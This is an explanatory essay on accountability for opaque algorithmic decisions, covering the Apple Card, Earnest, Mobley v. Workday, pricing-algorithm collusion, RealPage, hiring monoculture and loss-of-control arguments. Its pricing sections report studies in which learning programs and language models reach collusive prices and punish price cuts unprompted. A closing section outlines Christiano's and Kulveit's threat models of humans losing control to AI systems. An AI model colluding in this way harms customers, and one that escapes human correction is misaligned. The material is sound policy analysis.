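People who use something they can't explain aren't always to blame for the harm it does. Doctors prescribed aspirin before anyone understood how it worked, and they weren't to blame for every side effect. Whether a lender is to blame depends more on its precautions, such as testing the model on each kind of applicant and giving people a way to report mistakes. If a lender took every reasonable precaution and the model still refused someone because of a fault that no sensible test would have found, Matthias seems to be right that nobody is to blame. But the lender can still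 owe the applicant an explanation and a correction, and the law can require it to pay compensation. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise treat gaps in blame and in public accountability as separate problems.

### Many hands and the nearest person

Often several people are each slightly at fault. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands". When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, for example, a credit agency may have left out some records, a supplier trained its model on the incomplete data, an analyst checked only the average accuracy, and an officer approved the refusal in two minutes. Each can blame the others. Nissenbaum argued that accountability also suffers when people treat bugs as inevitable or blame the computer, and when companies claim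 ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. She recommended making software producers strictly liable, so that victims needn't prove who was at fault, but warned that compensation is no substitute for answering for the harm.

Blame can also fall on a single person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the impact to protect the people inside, a human operator can take the blame and so protect the system and its makers. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misread the situation. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors more than the automation that had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

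A loan officer with two minutes for each application is in a similar position. If she approves a bad recommendation, her managers can say she should have caught it, though they gave her no time to do so. But an officer who had eighteen minutes and ignored a letter from the applicant's employer had enough control to deserve some blame.

### The Apple Card complaints

Apple launched a credit card with Goldman Sachs in August 2019, and the bank made the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference, and he suspected a "black box" algorithm. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap. Within days, the bank reviewed both women's files and raised their limits to match their husbands'.

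The New York State Department of Financial Services then analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and found no evidence of discrimination, intentional or by effect, according to its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The bank could also identify the factors behind every decision that people had complained about to the department. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

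The department imposed no penalty, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency, including a rule that made customers wait six months to appeal against their credit limit. The bank explained its decisions to the regulator when asked, but not to the customers. US law required the bank to explain refusals to applicants, but not the size of the limits it granted.

The finding rests on a comparison of people with equivalent credit records, which can't detect unfairness in the records themselves. If a wife has little credit history because the couple put the mortgage in her husband's name, that counts as a legitimate reason for a lower credit limit under that comparison. The department acknowledged that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when lenders obey the law.

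The Apple Card did lead to penalties later, for other reasons. The CFPB ordered Goldman Sachs to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers, and fined Apple $25 million, for misleading customers and mishandling disputes (Bloomberg Government, *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe*, 2024).

### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

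The most serious allegation concerned a scorecard that people had written. Until September 2017, Earnest scored applicants who wanted to refinance student loans partly on their college's "cohort default rate", the average default rate among its former students. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The settlement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, also alleges that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Staff could have read the rule in the scorecard, but without a test they couldn't know how it affected different groups.

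Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendations. The state also alleged that, until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the model at their own discretion, with no written policy on how to decide. They could, for instance, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest then designed a model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce the decisions from its refinancing business. If that is right, the new model could have repeated individual underwriters' hunches after everyone had forgotten whose they were.

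When Earnest's software failed to generate a reason for a refusal, an employee also had to work out why the model had refused the application, "without insight" into the model. Other employees chose reasons from a menu, and when the real reason was missing they picked another. These employees could easily have become Elish's crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failures, but Massachusetts pursued the company. The settlement penalises no individual and releases Earnest's staff from the state's civil claims over the same conduct.

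Earnest must now test its models every year, stop using the cohort default rate, and adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions. It must also be able to check the accuracy of every reason in every refusal letter.

### Mobley v. Workday

Earnest built its own models, but when one company sells the software and another uses it, each may say the other made the decision. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says employers using it rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers.

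Workday argued that US employment discrimination law didn't cover software vendors. Before a hearing in May 2024, the court asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out every applicant who had attended a historically Black college, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. An employer unaware of the screening could deny intending to discriminate, so if the law didn't cover the vendor, there might be no one to hold liable for intentional discrimination.

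In July 2024, the court in *Mobley v. Workday* ruled that a vendor can be liable as the employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. An employer can't "escape liability for discrimination" by handing that work to someone else, as quoted in Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claim of disparate impact, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). At this stage the court had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, so it decided only that his suit against Workday could proceed.

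More than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination claim. In June 2026, the judge largely refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). In September, the applicants asked to sue as a class that could include millions of people. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied shared screening logic across employers, so one trial could settle whether it discriminated.

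Workday opposed the request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that each customer chooses whether and how to use the features. Workday also says that there is no evidence those features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

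The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated, and Workday has paid no penalty. If the judge breaks up the age group, as Workday asks, its members could still sue individually (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). But the applicants say that cost and complexity make this unrealistic (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026).

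Much depends on how closely recruiters followed the scores. Suppose recruiters at one employer rejected 98% of applicants with low scores and 60% of the others. The scores may then have determined many of the rejections, much as SCHUFA's score did in the European case, though recruiters might have noticed the same weaknesses themselves. If they rejected 80% of both groups, the scores may have made no difference. An applicant sees only a rejection or no reply.

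### Discrimination by effect in US credit

Disparate impact law works well for black-box models because the person suing doesn't have to prove intent. But the US government has been abandoning it in credit. National Law Review's *CFPB Issues New Fair Lending Rule on Disparate Impact Discrimination* quotes an executive order that makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible".

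Under the CFPB's revised Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not prohibit discrimination by effect. The National Law Review explains that a neutral criterion can still be unlawful if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic, such as race.

In the earlier example of proxies, the lender refused 78% of group A and 10% of group B, though nobody had chosen the three facts to stand for group membership. For a personal loan, the CFPB would no longer treat this as discrimination. For a mortgage, a court still could, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers discrimination by effect, known as disparate impact. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* therefore predicts that the CFPB's rule will matter most for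 credit cards, car loans and other loans not secured by a home. The US housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on disparate impact, but that wouldn't overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

The new rule also gives lenders less reason to look for disparities. Under the old one, a lender that never tested its model risked losing a case over an effect it didn't know about. Now, for a personal loan, it may have a federal defence if nobody intended the effect.

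Courts may reject the CFPB's reading of the Act. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group sued to challenge the rule on 29 October 2026. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that this could block claims over refusals made while the rule was in force. If so, a court could award an applicant nothing even if it agreed that she had suffered unlawful discrimination.

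State laws remain in force, but some claims under them rely on federal law. In the Earnest settlement, Massachusetts alleged that using the cohort default rate broke the federal Act, and therefore state consumer law too. That argument is harder to make under the new rule. But the state also alleged that the practice was unfair in itself under its own law, which doesn't depend on the CFPB.

### Supplier, bank, manager and board

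None of these three cases led to a penalty for an individual manager. The UK's senior managers regime, which began for banks in 2016, is meant to make such penalties possible. Regulators must approve people before they take certain top jobs, and each approved person has a written statement of their responsibilities. The table shows how duties for a model bought from an outside supplier would typically be divided.

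| Who | Main duty | Possible consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Deliver what the contract promises | The bank claims damages, up to any limit in the contract |
| Bank | Follow the rules, even in work it has outsourced | Regulators fine it or make it compensate customers |
| Senior manager | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in her area | Regulators fine or ban her |
| Board | Approve the policy on model risk and oversee the managers | Regulators act against the bank or against directors with senior manager roles |

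A manager isn't liable just because a model was wrong. The regulator must show that the bank broke a rule in her area and that she didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her job.

A case about ordinary software suggests how senior managers could be held responsible for models from suppliers. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he hadn't done enough to make sure the supplier was ready, even though the supplier had given assurances. He could be fined without having foreseen the particular faults. Most UK financial firms rely on suppliers' assurances for their most important bought-in AI systems, so their senior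 managers could face similar questions.

### Whether a named manager knows any more

Making a manager accountable for a model of 600 decision trees doesn't make the model easier to understand. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their overall approach to AI, far more than said they fully understood the AI they used. Most firms also reported three or more accountable people or bodies, so it may still be hard to tell who should answer for a particular harm.

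A named manager can still learn some of what the bank doesn't know only because nobody has checked. She can have staff compare results between groups, or fund loans to a random selection of applicants whom the model would refuse. She can also refuse to buy from a supplier that won't disclose its data. The bank might have skipped these steps if nobody's career depended on them. She could use them to learn how often the model was wrong and about whom, but not why it refused a particular person.

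Personal liability can also lead the person responsible to collect evidence that mainly protects her. An examiner might accept a file of SHAP charts as evidence that she took reasonable steps, even if the charts show little about how the model behaves. She might also reject a more accurate black-box model because she would be blamed if it failed, while the bank and its customers would get the benefit.

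A manager also needs staff to pass on what they find. Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, the officer never received one. Under the settlement, the head of a new oversight team is responsible for the tests themselves and for an inventory of the models, so that person should have at least some test results to review.

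## When many firms follow advice they cannot explain

Earnest's annual tests cover only Earnest's own models. Some harms arise only when several firms in a market use decision software, so each firm's tests can show good results even when its customers are worse off.

### Pricing software that learned to collude

Suppose two shops sell similar headphones, and each has software that tries out prices and favours the ones that earn the most. If both shops end up charging £80 instead of £60, each will find that the software raised its profits. Economists call this collusion if the high prices last because each shop expects its rival to punish a price cut. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements, and these shops haven't agreed to anything.

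Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn to collude by itself. In their simulated market, two programs choose among 15 prices in each round. Each program remembers only the last pair of prices, so it can face 225 situations. It keeps a table of 3,375 numbers, which estimate the long-run profit from each price in each situation. After every round, it updates one of them:

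new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. The programs can't communicate and have no instructions to cooperate.

The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0% (ordinary competition) to 100% (what the two firms would earn if they acted as a monopoly). The programs averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. If each firm would earn £100 a day under competition and £200 under monopoly, a result of 85% means each earns £185 a day.

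High prices could also mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced price cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. Programs set to give little weight to future profit, and so to later punishment, scored as low as 16%. Most of that 16% could have come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

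The researchers could read every number in these tables but still found the strategies hard to describe. The programs consistently punished price cuts, but otherwise their behaviour varied between runs with no recognisable pattern. A shop manager using such a program would see only a recommended price and a good profit.

### How realistic the simulations are

The programs learn very slowly, taking 850,000 rounds on average to settle with mid-range settings. If a shop changed its prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years. Prices start to rise much earlier, though, and a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, but it recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

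Real markets are also more complicated. The measure fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and to below 60% when a competitor entered and left at random. The researchers tested such complications one at a time. They did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which a rival's software might wrongly treat as an attempt to undercut it. They also note that programs of the same type may coordinate more easily than the varied software in a real market would.

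Language models seem to need far less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in a similar simulated market, where they reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, although nobody had told them to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose. A shop could therefore approve a harmless-sounding instruction to protect its long-run profit and not discover the instruction's effect until a competitor's software has a similar one.

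### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies real prices at petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how each one set its prices. Because stations that choose to adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers based their estimates on adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters.

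Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and Assad's 2020 working paper put the average increase there at 9%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. In two-station markets, the paper's estimates were a 28% increase if both adopted and no change if only one did. These are draft estimates, and the published ones may differ.

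Weaker competition is the more likely explanation, because if the software had predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors. But the researchers couldn't inspect the software. It may have learned to punish price cuts, or it may have followed a simple rule to match any cut within minutes, which would also leave a competitor little to gain by cutting. A station owner who compared his margins before and after would see that they had improved, but not why.

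### RealPage

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. US authorities accused it of using competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to each of them, a simpler method than learned punishment. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the data included new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software also had "guardrails", rules that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rents up.

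A landlord with ten empty flats might normally cut the rent because he doesn't know what his competitors' tenants are paying. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company, LivCor* (2026) alleges that sharing this information let landlords keep rents high when they would otherwise have lowered them.

According to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026), RealPage settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025, and a federal judge had approved the deal by 19 May 2026. With narrow exceptions, the software may now use only a landlord's own data and public information to recommend rents. RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' confidential data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It must let landlords reject its recommendations, and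 a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reports that RealPage paid no financial penalty under the settlement, and WSOC-TV reports that the company did not have to admit wrongdoing. In June 2026, a group of states was still suing RealPage and three property managers.

A court in Tennessee has approved settlements that pay renters in a separate class action (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use the software, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, so the payments don't prove that the software raised rents.

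The federal order limits the use of shared confidential data, but it would not stop two pricing programs from learning to collude by tracking each other's public prices, as the programs in the simulations did. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them together in a simulation of the market. No firm could run that test itself without its competitors' software, and sharing that software might well break competition law.

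### When everyone buys the more accurate model

Firms can also do worse as a group without any effect on prices. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms hiring from the same group of applicants in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy one from a supplier that sells the same ranking to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant left on its list.

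Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter ranks her first half the time, while the supplier's software does so 70% of the time. Any ranking that doesn't put her first puts her so low that no firm using it would hire her. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring her.

| Who buys the software | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
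| Neither | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Firm 1 only | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to buy the same hiring software. Each does better by buying it, whatever the other does. But if both buy it, each is less likely to hire a strong candidate than if neither had. When the shared ranking overlooks her, both firms do, whereas two recruiters working separately give her two chances to be noticed. However thoroughly one firm tested the software, it would correctly find it more accurate than its own recruiter.

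Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen no matter how accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. The first is that when two separate and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. The second is that the firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. The problem disappears if the software is accurate enough, which in this example means finding her more than 75% of the time.

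The loss also has a limit. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each chooses for itself. In the example, it is worth about 1.2 times as much (85% against 70%). The limit holds for any number of firms, provided that rankings are more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. There is no limit if rankings are badly biased, so the result is little reassurance where software consistently underrates members of one group. The result also covers only the value of the people hired, not what happens to everyone else.

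### Refused by every lender

A rejected loan applicant usually applies to another lender. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the applicants who would repay. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 3 in 10,000 of the good applicants who try all five will be refused by every one (0.2⁵ = 0.032%). If all five lenders use the same model with the same data and threshold, they will all refuse the same 2,000 in 10,000, although each lender's error rate is still 20%.

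Real lenders are somewhere in between. They may use different models but all get their data from the same credit reference agency, so the man whose file omits twenty years of borrowing abroad could get the same answer from each of them. Each refusal letter might give an accurate reason, but he wouldn't learn from any of them that the next lender will probably refuse him too. The job applicants suing Workday make a similar complaint about employers that use its software.

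One lender can't measure this problem from its own records alone, but a regulator could match applications across lenders and count the people every lender refused. It could then ask some lenders to use a different source of data, or to lend to a small random selection of these applicants. Buying a different model would help less if every model relied on the same incomplete files.

### Selling at the same time

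Similar advice can also destabilise financial markets. Suppose 30 funds use the same risk model, which recommends that each sell £100 million of a bond if its price falls by 3%. One such sale lowers the price by 0.1%, so a fund that tests the model on past prices finds that selling would barely lower the price. If all 30 sell together, the price falls another 3%, and the model may recommend selling again.

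Funds can lose money at the same time even if they don't share a model. In August 2007, several American funds that traded by formula lost large sums within days. Khandani and Lo suggested in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more funds had sold in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares that the others also held. They inferred this by simulating a common trading strategy, because they couldn't see the funds' trades.

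The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way during a crisis. It also warned that a weakness in a widely used model could make many firms misjudge the same risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from many countries, reported that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring such risks and lacked data.

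The Bank's 2026 survey provided a little of this information by showing how heavily UK financial firms rely on outside suppliers for their most important AI systems. To judge the risk of many firms making the same mistake, an authority would also need to know how many use the same model.

### The fear that firms will lose control

Some AI safety researchers expect competition to cause a more general loss of control. Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals they can easily measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't. In his scenario, as institutions rely on such systems, the measures diverge from what people want. By then, people understand too little of what is happening to correct it, and anyone who stops using the systems falls behind.

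Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Firms and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and voters. If AI takes over more of this work, firms and governments will have less reason to serve those interests. This can happen without any system rebelling, because each replacement makes sense to the organisation that chooses it. Economic power can then be used to weaken the laws that might have slowed the process.

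In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, because they have to change their procedures and learn what can go wrong. They think a system that a firm can't control is usually a bad product, and that more and more people will have jobs supervising AI. They accept that competition tempts firms to cut corners, but regard this as a familiar problem that regulators can deal with industry by industry.

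The evidence that competition pushes firms to defer is mixed. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% of 300 banking leaders surveyed said they would use a black-box model if it performed better than an explainable one. However, two of the three organisations behind the research, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI products to banks, and saying yes in a survey did not commit respondents to anything. In the hiring example, each firm gains by buying the shared software even though both end up worse off. But when a German petrol station adopted pricing software alone, margins in its local market did not increase. On credit data, models that people can read are often almost as accurate as black boxes, so a lender that insists on understanding its model may lose very little business.

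Christiano's worry about measurement only partly fits the pricing cases. The firms got what they measured, which was profit, at their customers' expense. But economists could detect the effect at petrol stations by comparing margins across markets, without knowing how the software worked. Outsiders will find it harder to detect harm that leaves no such trace, as when good applicants give up after several refusals.

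Evidence from 2026 gives some support to both sides on whether firms are keeping control. Very few UK financial firms had given AI agents broad autonomy, and the OCC gave its bank examiners a framework for assessing such systems. But 76% of the banking leaders in Gibson's article expect AI to make credit and risk decisions autonomously at scale by 2031. Only 18% said their controls on AI were fully in place, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that exceeded its limits.

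The RealPage case shows that a court can change how such software works across a whole industry, but that this can take years. Renters began suing in late 2022, and the court approved the limits on the software's data in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the result in support of their view, while Kulveit and colleagues could cite the delay in support of theirs. If software spreads through an industry in a year or two, a remedy that takes more than three years may come after firms already depend on the software.

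A firm can also lose the ability to go back to human decisions. Suppose a lender once had 40 officers, each of whom assessed 500 applications a month. It now uses a model for all 20,000 applications and has kept four officers to handle complaints. If it switched off the model, those four could assess only 2,000 a month, so it would have to stop nine-tenths of its lending. If its competitors had made the same cuts and had to switch off the same model, they couldn't take on its customers either.

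The lender could keep an old scorecard in working order to use whenever it had to switch off the model. This would cost far less than employing 36 spare officers, but a lender under pressure to cut costs might still let the scorecard go out of date. A regulator could require every lender to keep a tested fallback, so that none gained an advantage by going without one.
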